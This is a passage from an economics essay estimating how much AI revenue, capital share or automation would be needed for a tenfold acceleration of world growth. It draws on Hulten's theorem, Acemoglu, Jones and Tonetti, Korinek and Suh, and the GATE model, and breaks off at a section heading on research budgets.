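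However, this ratio is the wrong one for the growth target because GDP includes what people pay for a chatbot but leaves out nearly all of the surplus, as Collis and Brynjolfsson point out. The surplus is also hard to measure. *What is Generative AI Worth?*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, used choice experiments to estimate how much American adults would want to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, which brought the total surplus to $172 billion a year. The median was only $11.40. If all 115 million users had given the median value, the total would have been about $16 billion a year, so most of the estimated surplus comes from a minority who gave very high values.

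AI that people use at work is more likely to raise GDP, and the usual evidence is the time it saves. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) reconstructs an estimate that Anthropic based on conversations with its model Claude. In this reconstruction, workers use Claude for about a quarter of tasks and it cuts the time those tasks take by 80%, which saves 20% of all working time. For an employee who costs $100,000 a year, that time is worth $20,000. The multiplier would be 10 if the AI cost $2,000 a year, and higher if it cost less.

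Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks that such figures exaggerate the gain. He gives the example of spending five minutes a day with ChatGPT on literature reviews that would otherwise take him eight hours. If the hours saved count as work done, he now does 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But without ChatGPT he would not have spent eight hours a day on the reviews, so they must be worth less to him than eight hours of his other work. He guesses that much AI use is like this. If he is right, valuing the hours saved at the hourly wage gives a multiplier that is far too high.

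Displacement lowers the multiplier further, and can push it below 1 while the staff whom AI has replaced are still looking for new jobs.

Recent American growth figures provide a rough check on the multiplier. If half of the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic added to their run rates in 2026 came from American customers, a multiplier of 10 means that AI added about $500 billion to American output, or 1.7% of GDP. Data-centre investment already accounts for about a third of the year's expected 2.3% growth, so the rest of the economy would have had to shrink slightly. With a multiplier of 3, AI would have added about 0.5% of GDP, which fits much more easily within the expected growth.

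This check is crude because the gains from this year's spending may take years to appear, as companies reorganise their work around AI. But for now, a multiplier between 1 and 5 fits the evidence better than 10.

### Hulten's theorem

The second method replaces the assumed multiplier with a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose an industry becomes slightly more productive, meaning that it makes more from the same inputs. Hulten's theorem gives the effect on the productivity of the whole economy:

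gain in aggregate productivity = (industry's sales / GDP) × industry's productivity gain

If an industry's sales equal 5% of GDP and its productivity rises by 10%, aggregate productivity rises by 0.5%. If several industries improve, their contributions add up.

With 10% higher productivity, the industry can make 10% more from the same inputs, and at current prices the extra output is worth 0.5% of GDP. It could instead make the same amount as before and release workers and materials worth 0.5% of GDP for use elsewhere. In a well-functioning market economy the two are worth the same, because a dollar's worth of resources produces about a dollar's worth of output wherever it is used. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on who buys the industry's products. But it assumes efficient markets, so unemployment or large monopoly profits can make it inaccurate.

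The formula uses sales rather than value added because a more productive industry also gets more out of the inputs it buys. Suppose a model company sells $100 worth of AI and pays $30 for computing, so its value added is $70. If its productivity rises by 10%, it can produce $110 worth of AI at the old prices with the same staff and computing. The $10 gain is 10% of sales, while 10% of value added would be only $7.

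Hulten's theorem gives the same gain whether we count each company separately or treat the whole supply chain as one industry. In the earlier Cursor example, the three companies had sales of $100, $60 and $30. If all three become 10% more productive, the gain is $10 + $6 + $3, or $19. As a single industry, the chain sells $100 worth of AI to customers. Its productivity rises by 19%, because Cursor benefits from its suppliers' improvements as well as its own, so the gain is again $19. The AI revenue share, which avoids double counting, is therefore the right weight, provided that the productivity figure covers the whole chain.

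To apply the theorem to a tenfold acceleration, we need logarithms, because large changes consist of many small ones that compound. An economy that grows by 30% instead of 3% gains an extra ln 1.30 − ln 1.03, or about 0.23. If AI becomes *g* times as productive during the year and its revenue share stays constant, the required share is

*s* = 0.23 / ln *g*

| AI productivity at the end of the year | Required AI revenue share | In dollars, at today's GWP | Addition to world growth at today's 0.2% share |
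|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as high | 21% | $25 trillion | 0.2 points |
| 10 times as high | 10% | $12 trillion | 0.5 points |
| 50 times as high | 6% | $7 trillion | 0.8 points |

The required share falls slowly as productivity growth rises. Raising the gain from threefold to fiftyfold cuts the share only from 21% to 6%, because each further doubling of AI productivity saves the economy half as much money as the previous one. If the cost of some AI work falls from $100 to $10, the economy saves $90, and making the work ten times cheaper again saves only $9 more.

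To keep world growth at 30%, AI would have to repeat its tenfold productivity gain every year. In principle, a constant share of 10% would be enough, whereas the share keeps rising in the calculation that counts only the AI industry's own output. But five years of such gains would make AI 100,000 times as productive, and work that now costs a dollar would cost a thousandth of a cent.

Higher productivity also leads firms to invest more, which the formula leaves out. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply gains in TFP by about 1.5 to get the long-run gain in output per worker, according to Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025). The same factor would lower the required shares by a third, to 14%, 7% and 4%. The reduction would be smaller in the first year, since firms need time to build factories and install machines.

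### AI prices as a measure of productivity

Falling prices give an indication of the AI industry's productivity, which nobody measures directly. If an industry halves the price of the same product while its profit margins and the prices of its inputs stay the same, it must have become about twice as productive.

The answer depends on what counts as the same product. Korinek and McKelvey started with the price of a token, roughly a word fragment that a model reads or writes. For each level of benchmark performance, they tracked the cheapest model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The price per token fell by about 97% a year, so each year a dollar bought 35 times as many tokens. But models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year. Allowing for the longer answers gives the 94% decline mentioned earlier, a 16-fold gain.

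Other estimates differ widely. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score had fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found a factor of 5 to 10 a year for advanced models. It attributed about a factor of 3 to better algorithms, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition. That 3 is probably too low for Hulten's theorem, because the productivity of the whole supply chain should include cheaper hardware, though not lower profit margins.

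Korinek and McKelvey's factor of 16 gives a required AI revenue share of 8.4%. A factor of 5 gives 14%, and a factor of 50 gives 6%. The required share therefore varies much less than the conflicting estimates of the factor do.

A larger problem is that customers want finished work rather than benchmark answers. Suppose a task takes $1 worth of AI and $20 worth of an employee's time to check the result. If the AI becomes 94% cheaper, the cost of the finished task falls from $21 to $20.06, less than 5%. Many customers also don't get the full price decline because they pay for the newest model instead of buying last year's performance at a lower price. Korinek and McKelvey note that people often use an overpowered model for a simple task.

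The estimates can also be too low. Korinek and McKelvey's index includes a new level of performance only from the month after it becomes available, so that there is an earlier price to compare. If a model can do something that no earlier model could do at any price, the index leaves out the initial gain.

Falling prices also provide a test of the value multiplier. Suppose that AI revenue triples in a year while AI becomes *g* times as productive. The revenue share rises during the year, so the theorem has to be applied in many small steps, each using the share at that moment. If both increases are steady, the total gain per dollar of new revenue is ln *g* / ln 3. The multiplier is therefore 2.5 for a 16-fold productivity gain, 2.1 for a tenfold gain and 3.6 for a fiftyfold gain. To reach Greenblatt's multiplier of 10, AI would have to become about 59,000 times as productive in one year.

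With a multiplier of 2.5, AI revenue has to reach 16% of starting GWP by the end of the year. That is about $19 trillion, or around 80 times today's revenue, compared with 20 times for a multiplier of 10. Greenblatt's multiplier could still be right if users gain a lot in ways that AI prices do not reflect, for example by reorganising their companies, but price declines alone do not support it.

### Acemoglu's calculation

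Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, made the best-known application of Hulten's theorem to AI, which he circulated in 2024 and published as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He used the share of GDP that comes from the tasks AI affects instead of the AI industry's sales, and the savings on those tasks instead of AI's own productivity.

He took his inputs from earlier studies:

- AI could affect about 20% of the tasks in the American economy.
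- Using AI would be profitable within ten years for 23% of these, or 4.6% of all tasks.
- It would save 27% of the labour cost of a task. Labour makes up about 57% of the total cost, so the total saving is about 15%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.71%. Acemoglu then argued that even this is too high, because the studies behind the 27% looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Such tasks have clear measures of success, which many others lack. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the gain to about 0.53%.

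Both figures are ten-year totals, as the economist Tyler Cowen emphasised in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). The larger adds only about 0.07 percentage points a year. Cowen thought 0.71 points every year would have been a plausible estimate.

If AI cut the cost of the tasks it affects by as little as Acemoglu estimates, it could not accelerate growth tenfold within a year, even if it affected every task in the economy. If AI halved the total cost of the tasks it affects, a tenfold acceleration would require those tasks to make up about a third of GDP and firms to switch all of them to AI in the same year.

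Several economists have repeated his calculation with other inputs or extended it, including teams at the OECD, the IMF, the European Central Bank (ECB) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The table gives their results as Cunningham reports them.

| Estimate | Area | Addition to annual productivity growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | 0.07 |
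| Penn Wharton | United States | 0.15 |
| IMF | Europe | 0.2 |
| ECB | Euro area | 0.3 |
| OECD | United States | 0.25 to 0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | Not given | 0.68 |

The largest estimate is nearly ten times the smallest, although the methods are similar. Aghion and Bunel mostly disagree with Acemoglu's reading of the evidence for each input. The OECD team assumed savings of 30%, close to Acemoglu's figure, but also counted the benefit to an industry when its suppliers' prices fall. Penn Wharton expected labour savings to rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. Even the highest estimate is about one-fortieth of the 27 percentage points needed for a tenfold acceleration.

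A more fundamental objection is that these calculations cover only some of AI's effects. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu claims to assess AI's overall effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels, particularly faster research. The essay suggests that productivity growth could double if more scientific fields came to rely on computing. That would add far more than 0.07 points a year but still fall far short of a tenfold acceleration of total growth.

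In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) get much faster growth from an economic model called GATE. In its standard version, world growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of all economically useful tasks. The main difference from Acemoglu is that AI systems in GATE work like additional labour, and investors can keep adding more of them. Growth then comes from a rapidly expanding workforce as well as savings on existing tasks.

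Potlogea and Ho advise against taking GATE's numbers literally. The standard version predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely, and puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Acemoglu's inputs, by contrast, look too cautious given recent revenue. His total gain of 0.71% is about $210 billion a year at today's American GDP. If Americans buy half of the world's AI, they already spend about $118 billion a year on it. If that spending tripled again, it would far exceed his estimated gain years before his ten-year period ends. Either his total is too low, or much of the spending replaces spending on other software and services.

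### When the change is too large for the theorem

Hulten's theorem is a first approximation that is accurate for small changes in productivity, but a tenfold acceleration requires a large change in a short time. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019), David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out what the approximation misses. They compare Walmart with electricity production, each of which had sales of about 4% of American GDP. The theorem implies that losing the same fraction of productivity in either would do equal damage. But a large loss of electricity would be far worse, because shoppers can go to other stores while a factory without electricity stops.

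The theorem goes wrong here because sales shares change. When electricity becomes scarce, its price rises so much that people spend a larger share of their income on it, and each further loss of supply does more damage. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that accounting for the change in oil's sales share nearly triples the effect of the 1970s oil shocks, from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

The effect is the opposite for improvements. When an industry makes something essential much cheaper, people usually spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements matter less. Spending moves towards industries that improve slowly. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that this shift reduced total American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

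Whether a share rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers switch to whatever becomes cheaper. At an elasticity of 1, a product's share of spending stays constant when its price falls, and Hulten's theorem (in its logarithmic form) is exact even for large changes. Above 1, people buy so much more that the share rises. Below 1, the share falls. Cunningham gives a formula for the resulting gain in output, where *s* is the starting share, *g* is the productivity gain and *e* is the elasticity:

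new output / old output = ((1 − *s*) + *s* × *g*^(*e* − 1))^(1/(*e* − 1))

For example, he calculates that if people do 10% of their work five times as fast, output rises by 8.7% at an elasticity of 0, by 17.5% at 1 and by 40% at 2.

For a tenfold acceleration, the ratio of new to old output must be 1.30/1.03, or 1.26. Solving the formula for *s* gives the AI revenue share required at the start of the year.

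| Elasticity of substitution | AI 3 times as productive | AI 10 times as productive | AI 50 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 31% | 23% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 26% | 16% | 13% |
| 1 (constant share) | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 13% | 3% | 0.5% |

The elasticity matters most when AI improves quickly. At an elasticity of 0, the required share cannot fall below about 21%, even if AI becomes free, because the other 79% of the economy is no more productive than before. At an elasticity of 2, a fiftyfold productivity gain would require a starting share of only 0.5%, less than three times today's share. But AI sales would then have to rise from about $630 billion to more than $30 trillion within the year.

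Acemoglu's figures show how widely the answers can differ. Suppose AI affects 4.6% of tasks and makes them 158 times cheaper. With constant shares, this would be enough for a tenfold acceleration. But if the other tasks cannot be replaced at all, output rises by less than 5%, because 95.4% of the work would remain even if the rest were free.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of using AI has recently fallen 16-fold a year while the amount people use has risen 39-fold. If the lower price had caused the entire increase, the elasticity would be about 1.3, and the required share for a 16-fold productivity gain would be 5.6% instead of 8.4%. Much of the increase probably had other causes, such as new customers and models that could do new things, so the true elasticity may well be 1 or less.

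An elasticity that holds for a small AI industry may not hold for a large one. Cunningham gives the example of a machine that turns lead into gold and makes gold 99% cheaper. People now spend almost nothing on gold, so a calculation based on their current spending share gives a negligible gain. Once gold is cheap, they might make many ordinary things out of it and spend 1% of their income on it. At the old price, that much gold would have cost their whole income, so they would seem twice as rich. The true gain is somewhere in between, since most of the gold would only replace steel and other cheap metals. He therefore recommends estimating how demand changes at each price instead of assuming a single elasticity.

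For an AI industry that makes up 10% or 20% of GWP, evidence from whole industries is probably more relevant than the early growth of AI sales. Studies that Baqaee and Farhi cite find elasticities well below 1 between industries, though customers can substitute much more easily between competing firms within an industry. Customers can easily switch between AI models, for example, but cannot easily replace electricity, housing or food with AI. If the elasticity is between 0 and 1 and AI becomes ten times as productive in a year, the required AI revenue is between 10% and 23% of GWP, or roughly $12 trillion to $27 trillion.

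## Letting automation change the growth rate

In the calculations so far, growth stays fast only if AI sales rise sharply or AI delivers another large productivity gain every year. Automation could instead raise the economy's underlying growth rate. Investment can increase the number of machines but not the number of workers. If machines take over more of the work, investment can therefore expand more of the economy, and the same pace of technological progress produces faster growth.

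This approach uses the capital share instead of the AI revenue share. The capital share is the fraction of national income paid to owners of capital, which includes the machines and software that do automated work. AI companies would receive some of this income, but probably not most of it.

### The task model

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, start from a model that the economist Joseph Zeira published in 1998. Producing the economy's output takes many tasks. Workers do each task until someone finds a way to automate it, and from then on capital does it. In Zeira's version, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1, so each task keeps the same share of spending however cheap it becomes. Output is then

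*Y* = *A* × *K*^*α* × *L*^(1 − *α*)

where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is capital and *L* is labour. The exponent *α* is the weight of the automated tasks. It is also the capital share, because the owners of the machines receive what buyers pay for those tasks.

Suppose that technology improves by *g* percent a year. Output grows by *g*, plus *α* times the growth of capital, plus (1 − *α*) times the growth of labour. If the economy invests a constant fraction of its output, capital eventually grows as fast as output. Substituting one for the other and rearranging gives

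long-run growth of output per person = *g* / (1 − *α*)

Dividing by 1 − *α* accounts for a feedback loop. When better technology raises output by 1%, investment also rises by 1%, and in time so does the capital stock. That raises output by another *α* percent, which pays for more capital. The total increase in output is 1 + *α* + *α*² + … = 1/(1 − *α*) percent, which is 1.5% when the capital share *α* is one third and 10% when it is 90%.

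Labour's share of income is 1 − *α*, so growth per person rises tenfold if that share falls to a tenth of its present level and technology keeps improving at its current rate. If the capital share is now one third, labour's share has to fall from 67% to 6.7%, which raises the capital share to 93%. If technology also improves faster, the capital share doesn't have to rise as much. Frontier output per person grows by about 2% a year, so *g*, the rate at which technology improves, is now about 1.3%.

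| Growth of technology | Capital share needed for 20% growth per person | Capital share needed for 30% total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, 1.3% | 93% | 95% |
| 3 times as fast, 4% | 80% | 86% |
| 5 times as fast, 6.7% | 67% | 77% |
| 10 times as fast, 13.3% | 33% | 54% |

The last column allows for population growth of 1% a year, so output per person has to grow by 29%.

A capital share of one third fits the United States better than the world. If labour receives about half of world output, the capital share starts at one half, and the figures for 20% growth per person become 95%, 85%, 75% and 50%. With either starting share, the capital share does not have to rise if technology improves ten times as fast. AI would then have to accelerate research enormously, but would not need to take over any other work.

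### From capital income to AI revenue

About a third of output already goes to the owners of buildings, vehicles and other capital, most of which has nothing to do with AI. If the capital share rises to 80%, the additional capital income is 47% of output, which would otherwise have gone to labour.

AI companies would have sales on that scale only if they sold all the newly automated work as a service. But much of that work is physical. One calculation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) assumes that half of labour income pays for cognitive tasks, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Automating the rest would require robots or other machinery. When a factory buys a robot, the robot's maker is paid once, and the factory keeps what the robot earns over the following years.

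Firms can also run AI themselves. If a bank uses a freely available model on its own servers, the income from the automated work becomes part of the bank's profits. The bank pays chip, server and power companies, but no AI company reports any sales from it.

No reliable figures exist for these divisions, so suppose for illustration that half of the newly automated work is cognitive and that AI companies sell half of that, while other firms run their own systems for the rest. AI revenue is then a quarter of the increase in the capital share. That is 15% of GWP at a capital share of 93%, 12% at 80% and 8% at 67%, or between $10 trillion and $18 trillion a year at today's GWP. If AI companies sold all the automated work, these figures would be four times as high.

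AI companies may receive a larger share of income early on than later. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, suggest that computing power may earn very high returns while it is scarce. Once companies have built enough of it, which could take a long time, it may earn the same return as other capital.

### Building enough machines

Growth of 30% a year requires a huge amount of new capital. Suppose the capital stock is worth three times yearly output and 5% of it wears out each year. For the stock to grow by 30% in a year, the economy has to invest 35% of the stock's value. That is 105% of output, more than the economy could produce for investment even if people consumed nothing.

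At an investment rate of 25%, capital can grow by 30% a year only if it is worth about 0.7 times yearly output (0.25/0.35). A dollar of capital would then have to produce more than four times as much as it does now.

The formula for long-run growth leaves out this problem because it assumes that capital has already adjusted. If the capital share jumped to 93% tomorrow, with capital still worth three times output, an investment rate of 25% and technology improving at its old pace, capital would grow by only 3.3% in the first year and output by about 4.5%. Technology would slowly raise output relative to capital, but growth would take over 50 years to reach 10%.

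Growth is higher at first in the combinations with faster technological progress. With a capital share of 80% and technology improving three times as fast, output grows by about 7% in the first year, and growth reaches 10% after about 12 years. With technology improving ten times as fast, growth starts at about 15%. All these combinations lead to the same long-run growth rate, but only those with much faster technological progress come near it within a decade or two.

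A large jump in output from automation itself would shorten the wait, but Jones and Tonetti give a reason to doubt that this would happen. If firms automate each task as soon as a machine becomes as cheap as a worker, the switch saves them nothing at first, and the gain comes later as the machine improves. A sudden jump requires machines that are already much cheaper than workers when firms adopt them. This could happen if AI becomes able to do a job after years of falling computing costs.

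AI hardware may need less capital per dollar of output than the rest of the economy. At the rental prices that Carpinelli and colleagues quoted, a rack of servers in constant use costs only about 0.4 to 0.7 times what it earns in a year. But servers wear out or become obsolete quickly. If they last five years, depreciation is about 20% a year, and the required ratio falls from 0.7 to 0.5. The economy would also still need houses, roads and power stations, which cost many times what they earn in a year.

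Another possibility is to invest much more. Korinek and Suh simulate an economy that reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks humans can. Machines can then build more machines without any human labour, so output can grow even if technology stops improving:

growth = investment rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation rate

In the simulation, a unit of capital produces 0.5 units of output a year, and 10% of capital wears out each year. The economy eventually invests 56% of its output, so growth is 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18% a year, compared with about 2% in the business-as-usual scenario. People save so much because capital earns 40% a year after depreciation. Growing 30% a year with the same machines would require investing 80% of output.

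Korinek and Suh consider one scenario in which full automation takes 20 years and another in which it takes five, a range they base on a forecast by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Wages collapse in both because a worker can earn only as much as a machine that does the same job. As machines multiply, capital's share of income approaches 100%.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, get 30% growth with far less saving because they assume that AI workers are cheap. From an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs, and from the price of AI hardware at the time, they calculate that an AI as productive as the average American worker would cost about $15,000. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if

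cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the fraction of output that the economy saves and invests. At $15,000 per worker, *s* has to be about 20%, which is in line with what Western countries have saved in the past. All capital, including the AI workers, would then be worth about two thirds of yearly output, close to the 0.7 calculated above.

This result depends on two favourable assumptions. The first is that depreciation is small. If all capital depreciated at 20%, the required saving rate would rise to about a third. The second is that AI software can match the efficiency of the brain. If an AI worker cost $50,000 instead, the economy would have to save about 46% of its output. Delays matter less, since Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth falls only slightly if turning investment into working AI systems takes a few years.

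In the model, 70% of income pays for labour, human or artificial. Once AI workers vastly outnumber people, nearly all of that 70% is income from AI. This share is an upper limit on AI revenue rather than an estimate, because many firms might own their AI workers.

Land and minerals can limit growth even after machines have replaced all labour, because investment cannot produce more of them. In one version of their model, Korinek and Suh let such fixed resources earn 10% of income. Technology does not improve in that version, so growth eventually stops. If technology improves, Zeira's formula still applies, with the 10% in place of labour's share, and growth cannot exceed 13% a year at today's pace of technological progress. The 93% must therefore be income from capital that people can produce, but statistics on capital income often include rent from land.

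### Why automated work loses its share of income

Zeira's formula does not fit the past well. Machines have been replacing human work for at least 200 years, so both growth and the capital share should have risen steadily. In the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. One explanation, from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is that people invent new tasks as fast as they automate old ones.

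Aghion and colleagues instead set the elasticity of substitution below 1. At an elasticity of one half, people spend half as much on a task that has become four times cheaper. Spending therefore shifts towards work that improves slowly, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

Automating a new task raises the capital share, but the share falls as the tasks automated earlier become cheaper. Aghion and colleagues show that if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, output can grow at a steady rate while the capital share rises from zero to about one third and stays there. Workers still receive about two thirds of all income, even though machines eventually do almost all the tasks.

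Farming is the classic example. Benjamin Jones, who co-wrote that paper, uses it in his review of Davidson's report on explosive growth. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine harvester. But food has become so cheap that agriculture has fallen from about half of GDP to a couple of percent.

Computers show the same pattern. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that pays for computers rose to 4.3% around 2000 and has since fallen to 3.0%, while the amount of computing has grown enormously.

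Jones and Tonetti also estimate that American businesses had automated 33% of their tasks by 1950 and 81% by 2023. Over the same period, the capital share rose only from 35% to 42%. They calculate that if businesses had automated nothing further after 1950, productivity growth would have been 87% lower, even with the same improvements in machines.

The automation figures are much less certain than the income shares, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT to list tasks and judge when businesses automated them. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that gap shrinks to 0.1 points.

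This makes AI revenue hard to interpret. A rising share could mean that AI is taking over new tasks quickly, or that its prices are falling slowly. We would expect a falling share if AI had become extremely good at a fixed set of tasks.

### How much growth bottlenecks allow

A bottleneck is a task that stays slow or costly and limits total output however cheap the other tasks become. Jones and Tonetti, who call such tasks "weak links", calculate what happens if some tasks become infinitely productive while people and machines stay in their present jobs. If those tasks make up a share *s* of GDP at the start and the elasticity of substitution is *e*, then

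new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(*e* / (1 − *e*))

At an elasticity of one half, the exponent is 1, so output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). Making half of the economy infinitely productive would therefore only double output.

The table gives the share of GDP that would have to become infinitely productive to raise growth from 3% to 30% for a given number of years.

| Years of 30% growth | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.75 |
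|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 21% | 7% |
| 3 | 80% | 50% | 21% |
| 5 | 93% | 69% | 32% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 90% | 54% |

Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, a value they take from a survey of studies on how easily capital replaces labour. More recent papers have found values between 0.4 and 0.7. These estimates measure substitution between capital and labour, which includes firms' decisions to automate, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower.

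The shares in the table measure pre-automation spending on the tasks, which is mostly wages, rather than AI revenue. At an elasticity below 1, spending on a task falls to zero if the task becomes infinitely productive. An AI industry that automated 90% of the economy in this way would produce a decade of 30% growth but have no revenue at the end of it.

Jones and Tonetti assume that everyone stays in their present job, which also makes the required shares higher than under Cunningham's formula for Hulten's theorem. His formula allows people and machines to move to the tasks that are still scarce, so at an elasticity of one half, 11% of GDP is enough for one year and 69% for ten. Jones and Tonetti's assumption suits a single year better than a decade, because accountants and programmers could not all become nurses or electricians within a year, but many could within ten.

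The difference is large for cognitive work, which makes up about a third of GDP in Jones and Tonetti's example. At an elasticity of 0.3, making all cognitive work infinitely productive raises output by just under a fifth if the displaced workers do nothing else. If they all move to the remaining tasks and perform them as well as existing workers, output rises by nearly 80%. Spread over ten years, this would add about 6 percentage points to annual growth. Even on this generous assumption, perfect automation of cognitive work falls far short of a tenfold acceleration unless it also speeds up research or investment.

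Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so even infinite productivity in software alone would raise output by only about 2%, assuming an elasticity of substitution of one half.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. If machines improve as fast as they have in American business as a whole, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and reaches 9.6% in 2040. It then accelerates so much that income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some tasks always require people.

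In the main version of both simulations, the capital share stays at about 36% to 37%, although growth eventually explodes in the second. This seems to contradict the 93% from Zeira's formula. The results differ because automation leaves workers with fewer and fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour. The effect on output is the same as if workers had become more productive, which Zeira's formula would count as faster technological progress. A tenfold acceleration therefore does not require a very high capital share.

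If machines can eventually do everything, the capital share rises to 100%. If 3% of tasks always need people, the capital share eventually falls to zero, and growth slows to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Using the numbers for American business as a whole, growth is indistinguishable between these cases and the main version for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from early growth figures which tasks will prove impossible to automate.

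### Disagreement about the bottlenecks

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that much of the disagreement about AI and growth is about how much these bottlenecks matter. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) expects large gains to arrive slowly because faster growth requires automating the vast majority of the weak links. For example, computers invert matrices almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

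In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones and Tonetti's work, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, about three times the 9.6% in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation. Bayesian Investor mostly accepts Jones's view of the importance of powerful AI but expects automation to come earlier than Jones does.

The exchange between Davidson and Benjamin Jones covers the same disagreement in more depth. Davidson's case for explosive growth depends on a feedback loop. For most of history, new ideas raised output, which supported more people, who had more ideas. The loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. If AI can replace human labour in both production and research, higher output could pay for more AI systems, which would restart the loop.

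Jones considers 30% growth very unlikely. At that rate, he says, people would be about 1,000 times richer after 25 years (exact compounding gives about 700 times). Most of today's equipment would become obsolete within a few years, and its owners would try to prevent that. Some bottlenecks would also remain even with more machines. Self-driving cars replace drivers, but adding more of them does not get anyone across town faster and may make traffic worse. Faster trips would require a new kind of vehicle, and inventing one requires experiments, which take time.

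Davidson replied that large gains do not always need new infrastructure. If everyone consumed as much as people who now spend $1 million a year, output per person would be about 100 times as high, which would take 18 years at 30% growth. AI could also provide expert medical advice, teaching or business consulting to everyone. He accepted that such services would then become a smaller part of GDP, but thought output could rise a great deal first.

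His second point is more convincing than the first. Expert advice is scarce and expensive today, and AI can supply it without building much besides data centres. But people who spend $1 million a year also buy large houses, travel and other people's personal attention. Providing all that for eight billion people would run into the bottlenecks Jones describes.

GATE, the model behind Potlogea and Ho's estimates, includes bottlenecks of this kind. *GATE* (2025) describes the model's three linked parts: one turns investment into computing power and better software, one determines which tasks AI can do with them, and one calculates the effect on the economy. World growth in the model still exceeds 30% once AI can do 50% to 70% of economically useful tasks, according to Potlogea and Ho, who had expected the bottlenecks to slow growth more.

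The standard elasticity in GATE is about 0.6, twice Jones and Tonetti's, which makes the bottlenecks much weaker. Potlogea and Ho also tried a more cautious version in which AI developers keep only part of the value they create, investors are unsure how much AI will be able to automate, and workers cannot move to other tasks. World growth is then 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and still becomes explosive close to full automation.

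The GATE paper acknowledges that its model leaves out the slow spread of new technology and the robots needed for physical work. The model also leaves out general improvements in technology, which would make growth faster. The first two omissions matter more for the date of a tenfold acceleration, because AI's ability to do a task adds nothing to output until a firm has reorganised its work to use it.

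### The shares in the growth models

The main results of these models are about growth, wages or investment, and some also include a share of income or output. The table shows which quantity each model gives.

| Model | Growth | Related share |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | 18% a year after full automation | Capital's share of income, which approaches 100% |
| Jones and Tonetti, American business as a whole | 2.5% in 2075 | Capital's share of income, about 37% |
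| Jones and Tonetti, computer industry | 9.6% in 2040, explosive later | Capital's share of income, about 37% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Over 30% if AI workers are cheap enough | Labour's share of income, including AI workers, fixed at 70% |
| GATE | Over 30% with 50% to 70% of tasks automated | AI investment, 24% of GWP at the start |

Davidson's conclusion does not depend on any particular share of income.

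GATE's figure of 24% comes closest to AI revenue because it covers only AI rather than all capital. It is high because AI could eventually do work for which people now earn about $50 trillion a year, so it is worth spending a lot to get there sooner. The figure falls to around 15% if developers are cautious and investors are uncertain. By comparison, the five largest American technology companies plan to spend about 0.6% of GWP in 2026.

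AI investment can exceed AI revenue for several years, as it does now, but investors expect to get their money back. If AI investment stayed at 15% to 24% of GWP and earned a return at least as high as the economy's growth rate, the yearly income from AI systems would have to at least equal the investment. Some of that income would go to firms that use their own systems. If AI companies received half, their revenue would be at least 7% to 12% of GWP, or roughly $9 trillion to $14 trillion a year at today's GWP.

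## When a small revenue share could be enough

Most of the estimates so far put the required AI revenue at several percent of GWP or more. Growth could accelerate at a much lower share if AI did work, most obviously research, that costs little compared with its effect on the rest of the economy. AI revenue could also stay small if developers kept their best systems for their own use or gave them away.

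### The world's research budget

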